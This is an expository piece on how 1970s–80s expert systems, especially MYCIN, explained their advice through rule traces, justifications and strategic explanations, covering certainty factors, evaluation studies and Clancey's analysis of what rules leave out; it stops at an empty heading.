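# Explaining Expert-System Advice in Human Reasoning Terms

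## What an expert system is and what it means to explain its advice

An expert system, also called a knowledge-based system, is a computer program that gives advice by applying stored specialist knowledge to a case. Both names came into general use around 1975, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a book on MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised physicians on treating infections. Work on one such program, DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of organic molecules from laboratory data, had already begun in the mid-1960s. By the 1980s some expert systems did routine industrial work. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reported that XCON, at the Digital Equipment Corporation, configured over 97 percent of the orders for one line of computers.

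Many of these programs advise an operator, such as a physician, an auditor or the controller of a chemical plant, who remains responsible for the decision. An explanation is the grounds the program gives the operator for its advice. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later chapter of the MYCIN book, credits a 1973 essay by Gorry with a strong influence on the Stanford group. Gorry, who had worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT, wanted the program to identify the facts and steps in its deduction in terms a physician could understand, so that a specialist could correct any that were wrong.

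### The parts of the program

The knowledge base holds specialists' general knowledge of the subject. The case facts are what the program has recorded about the particular patient or plant, including any conclusions it has already reached. The inference engine is the procedure that applies the knowledge base to the case facts, and the user interface carries questions, answers and advice between the program and the operator.

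Early programmers did not keep these parts separate. *Knowledge Engineering*, also from the MYCIN book, gives an example from the first version of DENDRAL, where the atomic weight of carbon was written into a function that returned 12 when given the letter C. To add an element or isotope, programmers had to rewrite the function. Once they moved such facts into a data structure, adding one became trivial. The separation also matters for explanation, because a program can look up and print a rule stored as data, while only someone who reads the code can see a fact buried in a procedure.

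Filling the knowledge base is slow work. A knowledge engineer interviews a specialist, and usually neither knows much about the other's field. The specialist proposes a rule and the engineer enters it, then reruns old cases to check that the program still gets them right. If it does, the specialist tries new cases until the program fails, and the two start again. Even a willing specialist can leave things out. Feigenbaum (1977) wrote in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* that the specialist "knows more than he is aware of knowing", and that careful analysis of many specific problems can bring this private knowledge out.

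Feigenbaum's example was PUFF, a program for interpreting breathing tests at a San Francisco hospital. Engineers and a lung specialist derived 55 rules from 100 chosen cases, using under 50 hours of the specialist's time. Gaps and inconsistencies in the rules sometimes surprised or frustrated him. No textbook of the day contained the rules. Larger systems took far more work. XCON grew from roughly 750 rules to about 3,500, and Bobrow and colleagues put the effort at over 50 person-years.

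### Backward chaining on an invented case

Suppose that a reaction in a vessel gives off heat. Coolant carries the heat away, and the reacting chemical enters through a feed valve. The plant is invented, and so is its very small knowledge base, which contains two production rules (if-then statements that link conditions in a case to a conclusion or an action):

- Rule 1. IF the temperature in the vessel is rising, and the coolant flow is below normal, THEN the vessel is losing its cooling.
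- Rule 2. IF the vessel is losing its cooling, and the feed valve is open, THEN advise the operator to shut the feed valve.

Backward chaining means working from a goal to the rules that could establish it, and from those rules to the facts they need.

1. The goal is to settle whether to advise shutting the feed valve. The inference engine searches the THEN parts of the rules and finds Rule 2.
2. Rule 2 needs to know whether the vessel is losing its cooling. The case facts are silent on this, so it becomes a new goal, and the engine finds Rule 1.
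3. Rule 1 needs to know whether the temperature is rising. No rule has a conclusion about that, so the program asks the operator, who answers yes.
4. The program asks whether the coolant flow is below normal. The operator answers yes. Rule 1 now holds, and the engine adds "the vessel is losing its cooling" to the case facts.
5. The engine returns to Rule 2 and asks whether the feed valve is open. The operator answers yes, and the program prints its advice.

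If the operator had answered no at step 3, the engine would have dropped Rule 1 without asking about the coolant. The order of conditions inside a rule therefore determines which questions the operator sees. Shortliffe writes in *Details of the Consultation System* that MYCIN's builders generally put the conditions that appeared in the most rules first, to screen out rules that did not apply.

The program also needs a policy on when to ask the user for a fact and when to infer it. In Shortliffe's design, the program asked at once for facts a physician might know with certainty, such as a laboratory result. For matters that need judgment even from a clinician, it tried the rules first and asked only if they failed. Under the same policy, the plant program would ask for the coolant flow, which is a reading, but would try to infer a loss of cooling, which is a judgment, before asking about it.

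The same two rules can run in the other direction. In forward chaining, the engine starts from the readings, applies Rule 1 and then Rule 2, and reaches the same advice by the same logic. The behaviour differs, however, because a backward-chaining program asks a question only when a rule requires the answer for some goal. The program can therefore look up the reason for every question it asks.

### Three kinds of explanation

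The operator, before shutting the valve, wants to know why. One possible reply is a rule trace, which lists the rules and facts that the program used:

> The temperature is rising and the coolant flow is below normal, so the vessel is losing its cooling (Rule 1). The feed valve is open, so shut it (Rule 2).

The operator can use the trace to check the facts and follow the steps. For example, if a technician took the flow meter out of service that morning, its low reading means nothing, so neither Rule 1 nor the advice has any support. But the trace doesn't help the operator decide whether Rule 2 is a good rule.

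For that the operator needs a justification, which explains why a rule or step is sound, usually by cause, definition or evidence:

> The reaction gives off heat as long as the chemical enters. With too little coolant, the heat builds up, and shutting the feed removes its source.

Suppose that on one shift the plant adds chilled solvent through the feed line to slow the reaction. The solvent cools the vessel, so shutting the valve would make matters worse. An operator who reads the justification can see that it depends on the feed producing heat, which this feed does not do. The rule trace would not show the operator this, because it would be identical on both shifts.

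A strategic explanation gives the reason for pursuing one question or hypothesis before another. With two rules there is nothing to choose between, so imagine a fuller knowledge base that also covers faulty thermometers:

> Loss of cooling leaves less time to act than a faulty thermometer does, so the program checks for it first.

The operator learns from this explanation what the program has not looked at yet. If the thermometers on three unconnected vessels all began to climb in the same minute, the operator has good reason to check the instruments first. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) distinguishes concrete explanations of this kind from abstract ones. In its medical example, the question is whether a patient is receiving any medications. The concrete explanation is that the answer will help determine whether she is receiving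 penicillin. The abstract one adds the principle of asking a general question before a specific one, which a listener can apply to other cases.

In *Explaining reasoning*, a review of the field, Southwick (1991) makes the same three-way division and calls the types reasoning trace, deep explanation and strategic explanation. The review also shows that they differ in how much they require. A rule trace needs only what the knowledge base already contains. A justification needs a causal model of the subject, and a strategic explanation needs an explicit record of how the program orders its work, neither of which the valve program needs to give its advice.

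The word "why" refers to different kinds of explanation in this literature. When an operator typed WHY into MYCIN, the program displayed a rule trace from the current question up towards its goal. But *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) adopts a scheme from earlier work in which "why" explanations contain the justification and "how" explanations contain the trace.

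### Same answers, different programs

The valve advice depends on three yes-or-no readings (temperature rising, coolant low, valve open), which have eight possible combinations. A programmer could replace both rules with a table of eight rows that has "shut the valve" in the row where all three answers are yes and "no advice" in the other seven. The table would give the same advice as the two rules in every case. But it contains nothing that corresponds to "the vessel is losing its cooling", so the only explanation available for the advice would be the matching row.

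The table is an example of output imitation, which means giving the answers an expert would give, by any internal method. A reasoning model is a program whose builders also set out to represent how experts organise and use their knowledge. The difference is one of degree, since the two-rule program contains one judgment that a plant engineer would recognise but does not represent heat, which the engineer would reason about. A programmer could attach the justification about heat to the table as fixed text. The text would be true of the plant on most days, but it would lack fidelity, meaning that it would not describe what the program did.

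Working systems fall at different points along this range. Bobrow and colleagues observe that an autopilot performs at a high level with no explicit representation of knowledge, and that an ordinary payroll program contains tax rules but commits them in advance to a single use. PUFF had explicit rules, and Feigenbaum reported that its diagnoses agreed with the specialist's in roughly 90 to 100 percent of comparisons on 150 new cases, depending on the disease and on how close a match counted as agreement. At that stage PUFF printed only its conclusions. Feigenbaum expected that a little more work would let it display its line of reasoning as MYCIN did. That is plausible given the rules, but the agreement figures are not evidence for or against it, because a program that reached the same diagnoses without explicit rules would have had the same figures.

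The Stanford researchers made different choices about how much of the expert's reasoning a program should reproduce. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, wrote that a consultation program "need not be a psychological model". For them it was enough that program and expert used similar knowledge to reach similar answers. Hasling and colleagues, working on MYCIN's successor, set out to model human reasoning and to represent the diagnostic procedure explicitly. Psychologists have a stricter standard, associated with Zenon Pylyshyn. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a post in a University of Southampton discussion archive, distinguishes "weak equivalence", a match of inputs and outputs, from "strong equivalence", an exact match at the level of the program that the mind runs. A useful explanation doesn't obviously require strong equivalence. The operator at the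 valve needs to hear about heat and coolant, whether or not the program steps through them as an engineer's mind would.

### Three aims that pull apart

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Debugging mainly serves the system's builders. For the operator, the main purposes are getting advice accepted, detecting wrong advice, and teaching, which writers on expert systems often don't separate. Lacave and Diez (2004), for example, combine acceptance and detection in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, where they say that without explanation, users could not reject a wrong recommendation and would be reluctant to accept a right one.

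Acceptance is the easiest of the three to measure. Ye and Johnson (1995), for example, found in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* that justification was the most effective kind of explanation for changing auditors' attitudes towards a system. But acceptance is a good result only when the advice is right. Suppose a program is right in 90 cases out of 100. An operator whom the explanations persuade every time makes 90 good decisions and falls into over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong advice, ten times. A second operator uses the explanations to reject six of the ten wrong recommendations, but also rejects two of the 90 right ones, which is under-reliance. If every rejection leads to the opposite action, and that action is right whenever the advice was wrong, the second operator makes 94 good decisions, four more than the first, while accepting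 only 92 percent of the advice.

Southwick warned that some explanations may leave a user happy with a conclusion but without the information needed to refute it. He proposed judging an explanation by whether it enables the user to act on or refute the conclusion. This test is harder to pass than user satisfaction, and fairer to a user who is responsible for the outcome.

Teaching makes different demands. A practising controller may already know why a hot vessel needs coolant and want only a reminder of which readings triggered the advice. A trainee needs the cause and the general strategy, and has time for both. A long lesson could get in the controller's way during an alarm, and a bare trace could leave the trainee with only a rule to memorise. *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations* (Dhaliwal and Benbasat, 1996) proposes studying the effects of explanations on learning,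 on perceptions of the system and on users' judgments separately, since a gain in one need not bring a gain in another.

### The problem

An operator must decide case by case, sometimes within minutes, whether to act on advice from a program that is usually right. The program's past record shows how often it is right, but not whether it is right in the current case. To judge that, the operator needs the facts the program used, the reasons its rules hold and some account of what it left unexamined. A program can match a specialist's answers while containing only the first of these. Anyone who wants it to provide the other two must learn more from the specialist than the advice itself requires, then test whether operators who receive this information catch more of the program's errors.

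## MYCIN in the 1970s: explaining advice by showing the rules

MYCIN could show a physician the rules and facts behind a conclusion during the consultation. The facility began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe, whose 1974 dissertation described the program, had added a command called RULE, which printed MYCIN's current rule in the programming language Lisp. The group realised that an English version of the rule would partly explain to a physician why the program had asked its question, and by 1973 MYCIN could print one. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY, which a physician could repeat to follow the reasoning up to the main goal, and added HOW for following it down.

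### Turning rules into English

MYCIN first dealt with bacteremia (infection of the blood) and later with meningitis as well. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes a knowledge base of about 400 rules, all built from 60 functions. The rules could be translated because they used so few functions.

Rule 009 identifies an organism as *Neisseria* if it is round and gram-negative (meaning it loses the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain). The condition about the stain is written in Lisp as `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`. SAME is the function, CNTXT stands for the organism under discussion, GRAM is the attribute and GRAMNEG is its value. The programmers wrote one English template with blanks for SAME, and a phrase for each attribute. MYCIN filled in the blanks and printed "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg".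 The rule's conclusion is `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`. TALLY holds the certainty of the conditions, and 800 is the strength of the rule on a scale of 1,000. MYCIN printed this strength as "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)".

A specialist could therefore add a rule without anyone writing an explanation for it, provided the rule used existing functions. The templates also let the program search its own rules. To list every rule that could identify *Neisseria*, it took the rules that concluded about IDENTITY and kept those with NEISSERIA in the value slot. Because the English came from the same expression that the inference engine ran, it could not fall out of date the way a programmer's comments often do when the code changes.

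MYCIN could give such faithful explanations only for what its programmers had put into rules. The procedure that chose the drugs was at first ordinary Lisp code, so MYCIN could not explain its choice of treatment the way it explained its diagnosis, even though the treatment was the advice a physician would act on. William Clancey later worked on moving that procedure into rules.

### Up with WHY, down with HOW

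A single rule could explain only one step of MYCIN's reasoning. To explain a chain of steps, MYCIN recorded each consultation as it ran, in a structure its designers called the history tree. Each node was a goal, marked to show whether the program had tried to reach it by asking the physician or by trying rules. For each rule, the tree also held the outcome and, if the rule failed, the condition that stopped it. Each new goal went below the goal whose rule had called for it.

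Scott and colleagues printed part of one such tree together with a dialogue about it. The consultation concerned an organism from a blood culture. After fourteen questions the goals stood like this:

- Find the identity of the organism (using Rule 003).
  - Find the category of the organism (using Rule 037).
    - Find out whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital (question 15).

In question 15, MYCIN asked whether the infection was hospital-acquired, and the physician typed WHY. Because "why" can mean several things, the program first printed that it took this to mean why the information mattered. It then moved one level up its tree of goals and printed the goal there, which was to determine the organism's category, and then the rule connecting the question to that goal.

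The program divided the conditions of Rule 037 into those already established and those still open. It had established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning able to grow with or without oxygen. It had yet to establish that the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. If that was also true, the rule would give evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The rule also gave weak evidence, 0.1, for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

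The physician typed WHY again, this time to ask why the category mattered. MYCIN went up another level and printed that the category would help identify the organism, along with Rule 003, which applies to cultures from a sterile source such as blood. The rule compares the oxygen requirements of the category's known members with those of the organism in the culture. Each member that matches becomes a possible identity, with evidence of strength 0.9.

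HOW goes in the other direction. MYCIN numbered every statement in its answers, and the physician typed HOW 1.3 to ask how it had established that the organism was facultative. The program looked below that statement and found Rule 027, which had given 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing only without oxygen). When the physician typed HOW 1.1 to ask the same about the gram stain, MYCIN answered "You said so" and referred to question 11. If a physician asked HOW about a goal that was still open, MYCIN printed how it would try to reach that goal.

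A physician could catch a misread stain this way, because the screen now showed the reading and its source. But the physician could not learn why an infection caught outside hospital should point to one family of bacteria, because the rules did not contain such reasons. Clancey later analysed this gap.

### A separate routine for each kind of question

MYCIN also accepted questions typed in English, mostly after it had given its advice. It looked up the words in a dictionary of about 1,400 entries and compared the result with some 50 patterns to classify the question. Each type of question had its own routine, which the designers called a specialist. A programmer who understood how the inference engine chose and abandoned rules had written that knowledge into each routine by hand. Because the routines did not read the engine's code, anyone who changed the engine would have had to check them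 as well.

The routine for negative questions first found every rule that could have produced the missing conclusion, then used the history tree to identify what had prevented each one from doing so. When a physician asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, the routine found only one rule that could have suggested it, Rule 033. MYCIN had never tried that rule because it requires a round organism, and MYCIN had already established that this organism was a rod.

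Another physician asked whether MYCIN had obtained the result of a blood count. It had not, because only Rule 109 used the count, to help decide whether the organism was a contaminant, and the program had never needed to determine that. Physicians could learn from answers like this what the program had left unexamined, but only if they thought to ask.

The routines were limited. None of them could compare two organisms, for example, so a physician who wanted to know whether they were the same had to ask for the identity of each. The program also did not keep track of the conversation, so every question had to be complete in itself. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a later chapter of the MYCIN book, concedes that the question-answering system was not very robust and that new users needed time to learn how to phrase their questions.

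### What the numbers meant

The figures in these answers are certainty factors, which run from −1 for a conclusion that is certainly false to 1 for one that is certainly true. When two pieces of evidence with positive factors X and Y support the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them with the formula

X + Y(1 − X).

When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainty factors X and Y, MYCIN combined them as X + Y(1 − X). If one rule supported *E. coli* at 0.6 and another at 0.5, the result was 0.6 + 0.5(1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total can never exceed 1. Before combining the factors, MYCIN multiplied each one by the certainty of its rule's conditions, so a rule contributed its full factor only if its conditions were certain.

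MYCIN displayed the running total on request. When asked how it had concluded that an organism was *E. coli*, it listed three rules and the total after each one (0.47, 0.55 and 0.74). It also reported that the physician had earlier put *E. coli* at 0.3.

Early versions of MYCIN subtracted contrary evidence from supporting evidence, which caused trouble. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the chapter of the MYCIN book on certainty factors, describes eight or nine rules building a conclusion up to 0.999, and then a single contrary rule at 0.8 reducing it to 0.199. That was just below the 0.2 cutoff, so many of MYCIN's tests would treat the finding as unknown. From about 1977, the program divided the difference by one minus the smaller figure. In this example, it would divide 0.199 by 0.2, leaving the conclusion at about 0.99.

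A physician could easily misread the numbers, because many combined how likely something was with how much it would matter. Under one rule, MYCIN suggested treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas*, although several other organisms also infect burns. The specialists had given *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. MYCIN's explanation did not separate the danger of an infection from its likelihood.

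The numbers were also less precise than they looked. In 1979 Clancey and Gregory Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale. When the scale had only four values between 0 and 1 (0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1), the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases, but the treatment changed in only one. The advice evidently did not depend on fine tuning, and a physician had little reason to care about the difference between *E. coli* at 0.74 and *Bacteroides* at 0.70, which MYCIN printed side by side.

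The theory behind MYCIN's certainty factors proved weaker than the system's performance. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later showed that their original definition was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. Its reinterpretation also required the pieces of evidence to be independent of one another given the hypothesis, so a single fact reflected in two findings would be counted twice. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe favoured belief networks, a similar representation based on probability theory.

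### The case against imitating the expert's mind

Patrick Suppes, a professor on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed the group early on about whether the certainty factors were meant to model how expert physicians think or how they ought to think. The group answered that it was neither. They wanted a program whose decisions were as good as an expert's and "intelligible both to experts and to the intended user community".

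In 1977, Scott and colleagues applied the same view to the whole program, stating that it need not be a psychological model if its knowledge was similar to an expert's. Their original statement required the program and the expert to reach the same answer. The 1984 revision allowed similar answers too, which is more realistic for a field where specialists often disagree, as MYCIN's evaluators showed.

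This position has much in its favor. The physician in the dialogue wanted to check whether the organism was a gram-negative rod and whether such an organism, acquired outside a hospital, pointed to the Enterobacteriaceae. These are medical questions, which the physician can settle without knowing whether specialists reason backwards from goals. MYCIN's builders chose backward chaining mainly for convenience, according to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, and not because specialists reason that way. A program that controls the conversation can ask for answers of one or two words, so it doesn't have to understand a physician's free description of a patient.

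Modelling physicians faithfully would also have meant modelling their lapses, such as forgetting rare diseases. The evaluators of MYCIN's meningitis advice quoted a medical maxim that a doctor has to think of a disease to recognise it, and pointed out that a rare disease stayed in the program once someone had entered it.

According to the 1977 paper, printing the rules is enough of an explanation provided they contain enough information to show why the program acted as it did. Rule 037 meets this condition for a specialist who already knows why the place of infection matters, but not for a physician who doesn't. The position is therefore more convincing as a claim about how the program needs to reason than about what it needs to contain, because knowledge "similar" to an expert's could mean just the expert's rules or also the understanding behind them.

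Some of MYCIN's builders came to doubt the position for a different reason. *The Problem of Evaluation*, also from the book, repeats that they never meant MYCIN to simulate human problem solving in any formal way, but adds that expert-level performance itself might require closer attention to how experts solve problems.

### Testing the advice

The group tested MYCIN's advice three times. In the first study, five infectious-disease faculty and fellows at Stanford reviewed fifteen bacteremia cases. In the second, ten specialists, half of them from elsewhere, reviewed another fifteen. Approval was about 75 percent both times. This disappointed the builders, but they did not know what a human specialist would have scored. The reviewers also knew that they were judging a computer, and some of their comments were about whether a computer should be doing this at all.

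The third study, *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), dealt with both problems. It compared MYCIN with human prescribers on ten cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods had chosen difficult and varied cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious-disease faculty members, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student all had to choose drugs from the same written summaries, before anyone had identified the cause. The treatment the hospital had actually given served as a tenth prescription for each case.

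Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written which, or that one of the prescribers was a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge considered it equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative. The MYCIN book reprints the study in edited form as *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, with these results:

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases accepted by most judges (of 10) | Cases where a treatable infection went uncovered |
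|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Hospital's treatment | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's 65 percent compares with an average of 55.5 percent for the five faculty members. MYCIN also used drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the hospital's doctors missed nothing, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been enough.

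MYCIN's margin over the best faculty member was two ratings out of 80, on ten cases. Yu and colleagues report a significant difference among the ten prescribers taken together (p < 0.01), but this does not establish that MYCIN was better than any particular specialist. The judges also often disagreed with each other. A later analysis in *The Problem of Evaluation* found that any two of them agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59 percent of the time. When the judges' own choices were scored in the same way, using the other judges' ratings, they averaged about 70 percent, and half of the judges did better than MYCIN. These results suggest that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists did on difficult cases.

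The study evaluated only MYCIN's recommendations. The judges saw a case summary and a list of drugs in a standard format, without the program's rules or its answers to WHY. The blinding more or less required this, since a printed rule would have revealed which prescriber was the program. The study also did not include a physician who received MYCIN's advice and had to decide whether to follow it, so it provides no evidence on whether the explanations would have helped anyone spot the three cases in which MYCIN's advice did not receive approval from most of the judges.

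### What physicians said they wanted

MYCIN's builders had assumed from the start that physicians would reject a program that could not explain its advice. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* acknowledges that this was an intuition, which only a controlled study in a working clinic could have tested. In 1980 they took the less ambitious step of asking physicians for their opinions.

Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians. The physicians rated fifteen statements about what a consultation program should be able to do or should avoid, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The program's ability to explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions had the highest average rating, 1.42, and the physicians varied less on this item than on any other. Being available at any time and place came second at 1.14.

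They were much more tolerant of mistakes. The demand that a program never make an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, and the demand that it never err in planning treatment scored −0.25. A physician who expects a consultant to be wrong now and then has a reason to want the consultant's advice explained.

Simulating physicians' thought processes came seventh, at 0.64, well behind explanation. This gives some support to the view that a program can explain itself without being a model of the mind. But the score was positive, so on average these physicians would have liked something that Scott and colleagues considered unnecessary.

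The 146 physicians were a sympathetic sample. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were the 41 percent who replied to a mailing sent to 149 of Stanford's clinical faculty and affiliated local doctors. Teach and Shortliffe caution in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, because almost everyone in the study was an academic or had academic ties. In their recommendations, however, they write that there is no reason to expect a national survey to turn out very differently. The caution in the footnote is safer to follow, although ratings on this part of the questionnaire varied little between academics and private practitioners.

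A larger difficulty is that the top-rated item was ambiguous. A physician who wanted to see the rules and one who wanted the underlying cause could both agree strongly that a program should explain its decisions. Neither was looking at an actual explanation when answering. Teach and Shortliffe nonetheless concluded that physicians would clearly reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate. The survey shows that physicians said they valued explanation, which is weaker evidence than watching them use one program that explains its advice and one that doesn't.

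### Why MYCIN stayed in the laboratory

Physicians never used MYCIN routinely. Work on it had largely stopped by late 1978, though the program remained in use for demonstrations and student projects. The builders decided against a clinical trial because they expected physicians to find MYCIN unacceptable, for reasons they called mundane.

Most physicians were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine, and a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour when the machine was busy. Two of the project's infectious-disease specialists were also leaving, funders had little interest in extending a program that already worked, and the researchers wanted to turn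 to its shortcomings as computer science. Within five years, new antibiotics had made much of MYCIN's advice out of date.

MYCIN could explain its reasoning, so lack of explanation is not on this list. This shows that explanation isn't enough to bring a program into use. Whether explanation is necessary remains open, because physicians at the bedside never had the chance to accept or reject the advice. *The Problem of Evaluation* observed that essentially no expert system had yet been formally tested for acceptance by its intended users.

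The backward chaining behind MYCIN's answers to WHY also prevented physicians from volunteering information. A physician who knew the crucial fact about a patient had to wait until the program prompted for it.

The group reversed this arrangement in its next program, ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy and went into limited use at Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. Physicians entered what they thought relevant, in any order, on a screen that looked like the paper form they had filled in by hand. A session took five to seven minutes.

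## Clancey's analysis, 1979 to 1984: what the rules leave out

MYCIN's builders expected that if physicians could read its rules, students could learn from them. William Clancey tested this with GUIDON, a program that taught medical students from MYCIN's knowledge base, which by then held some 450 rules and tables. GUIDON was running by early 1979, and *Tutoring from MYCIN's Knowledge Base*, part of the MYCIN book, describes it as the first tutoring program built on a complex expert system. Clancey found that the rules did not contain enough to teach from, and he spent the next several years working out what was missing.

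### A student's good answer

GUIDON took a case that MYCIN had solved, let the student ask for facts and propose diagnoses, and compared the student's answers with MYCIN's. About 200 additional rules governed the teaching. Clancey had kept these separate from the medical knowledge, so after about an hour of adjustments he could also use them to teach structural engineering from another expert system's rules.

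In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, Clancey (1986) describes a session that changed his view of the medical rules. The patient was 34 and had some early signs of meningitis. A student proposed the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for that conclusion, yet MYCIN had a rule that suggested *Neisseria* for patients between 15 and 55. Because other conditions of the rule were still open, MYCIN had not yet drawn any conclusion about the organism, and GUIDON would have rejected any reason the student gave.

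Accepting any fact that appears in a relevant rule would not have solved the problem. Another rule suggested *Diplococcus pneumoniae* if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. Here the age condition is a filter that only prevents the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. The fact that a patient is 34 is no reason to suspect *Diplococcus*. MYCIN stored this filter in the same form as the age condition in the earlier rule, where age is evidence.

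### The tetracycline rule

One short rule had puzzled Clancey since his first months on the project in 1975:

> IF the patient is under 8 years old, THEN do not prescribe tetracycline.

(His later papers give the age as 7.) He wrote an essay that April asking why the rule was so difficult to understand. He knew what all the words meant, as he recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), but he could not see why the rule was correct. The reasoning behind it runs as follows:

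1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds chemically to the growing bones and teeth, a process known as chelation.
3. The child's permanent teeth become discoloured.
4. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change in the body.
5. The physician should therefore not give the drug.

The rule contains only the beginning and end of this chain. A physician who knows the middle can also judge when to break the rule. If tetracycline were the only drug available for an infection that might kill the child, stained teeth would be the lesser harm. A physician can't make this comparison from the rule alone, because it omits what harm the drug does and how serious that harm is.

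The Stanford group often called such rules compiled knowledge, meaning knowledge reduced to a short association without the supporting steps. MYCIN could work without these steps because they hardly vary from one patient to the next. Chelation happens in every young child who takes the drug, so a rule doesn't need to test for it. Wallis and Shortliffe noticed the same kind of omission in a rule for combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with a second type of antibiotic. The rule left out the reason for combining them, which is that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

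### Four kinds of justification

Clancey went on to study the whole rule set. He first published the results in a technical report, *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), then in a 1983 journal article, which the MYCIN book reprints in edited form as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. He found that the rules rested on four kinds of justification:

- **Identification.** The rule classifies something by its properties. If an organism is a gram-negative rod that grows only without oxygen, it may be *Bacteroides*.
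- **Cause.** A causal process links the two halves of the rule, as in the tetracycline rule.
- **World fact.** The rule depends on common knowledge. If the patient is male, he is not pregnant.
- **Domain fact.** The rule follows from a definition within medicine. If a patient took a drug by mouth and the gut absorbs it poorly, the patient has not received an adequate dose, because "adequate" means that enough of the drug is present in the body.

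Stating the property, common fact or definition behind a rule is usually enough to explain it. A causal rule also needs an account of the mechanism, which is sometimes unknown. Following Szolovits and Pauker, Clancey separated causal links whose mechanism is well understood from complications, where physicians know which condition leads to which but not exactly how, and from bare correlations. Most of MYCIN's causal rules described complications, so even a complete record of what specialists knew would have left many rules without a full mechanism.

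### From a low white-cell count to *E. coli*

Another causal rule applies when a complete blood count is available and the white-cell count is below 2.5 units. It suggests *E. coli* (0.75), *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.5) and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.5). Nothing in the rule connects a shortage of blood cells with these three bacteria in particular. Clancey supplied the connection:

1. A white-cell count below 2.5 indicates leukopenia, a shortage of white blood cells.
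2. Leukopenia is a form of immunosuppression.
3. An immunosuppressed patient is a compromised host, meaning someone whose defences against infection are weak.
4. Bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can infect a compromised host.
5. These bacteria include gram-negative rods and the family Enterobacteriaceae.
6. *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella* belong to these groups.

The chain goes from a laboratory figure to the general idea of weak defences, then to particular organisms. MYCIN contained almost none of this chain. Leukopenia was not one of its terms, and its knowledge base did not record that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The condition about the blood count is another filter, which stops the program from asking for a white-cell figure when the laboratory has not done the test.

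Clancey argued that people want to know what role a fact plays in the infection as a whole before they want finer detail, such as what white cells do to bacteria. He also argued that they find a rule satisfying once it connects with a pattern they already know, in this case an invader meeting a weakened defence. The same pattern makes other rules easier to understand. For example, steroid drugs suppress the immune system, so a rule about steroids joins the same chain at step 2.

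Even a complicated rule could have a simple idea behind it. MYCIN interpreted the protein level in a patient's spinal fluid with a table of five ranges, each with its own certainty factors for up to four types of meningitis. An expert summarised the table by saying that a level under 40 made him think of a virus, and a level over 100 made him think of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. When asked to generalise further, he said that a low level suggested a short illness and a high level suggested a severe or long one.

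Clancey also describes a program that applied the idea to MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It restated the evidence in each rule as a step in the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism to *Diplococcus*, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs, and that the patient is a compromised host. The reader still had to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat and that the blood can carry it from the lungs to the membranes around the brain, which is reasonable to expect of a physician but not of every student.

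### The layers around a rule

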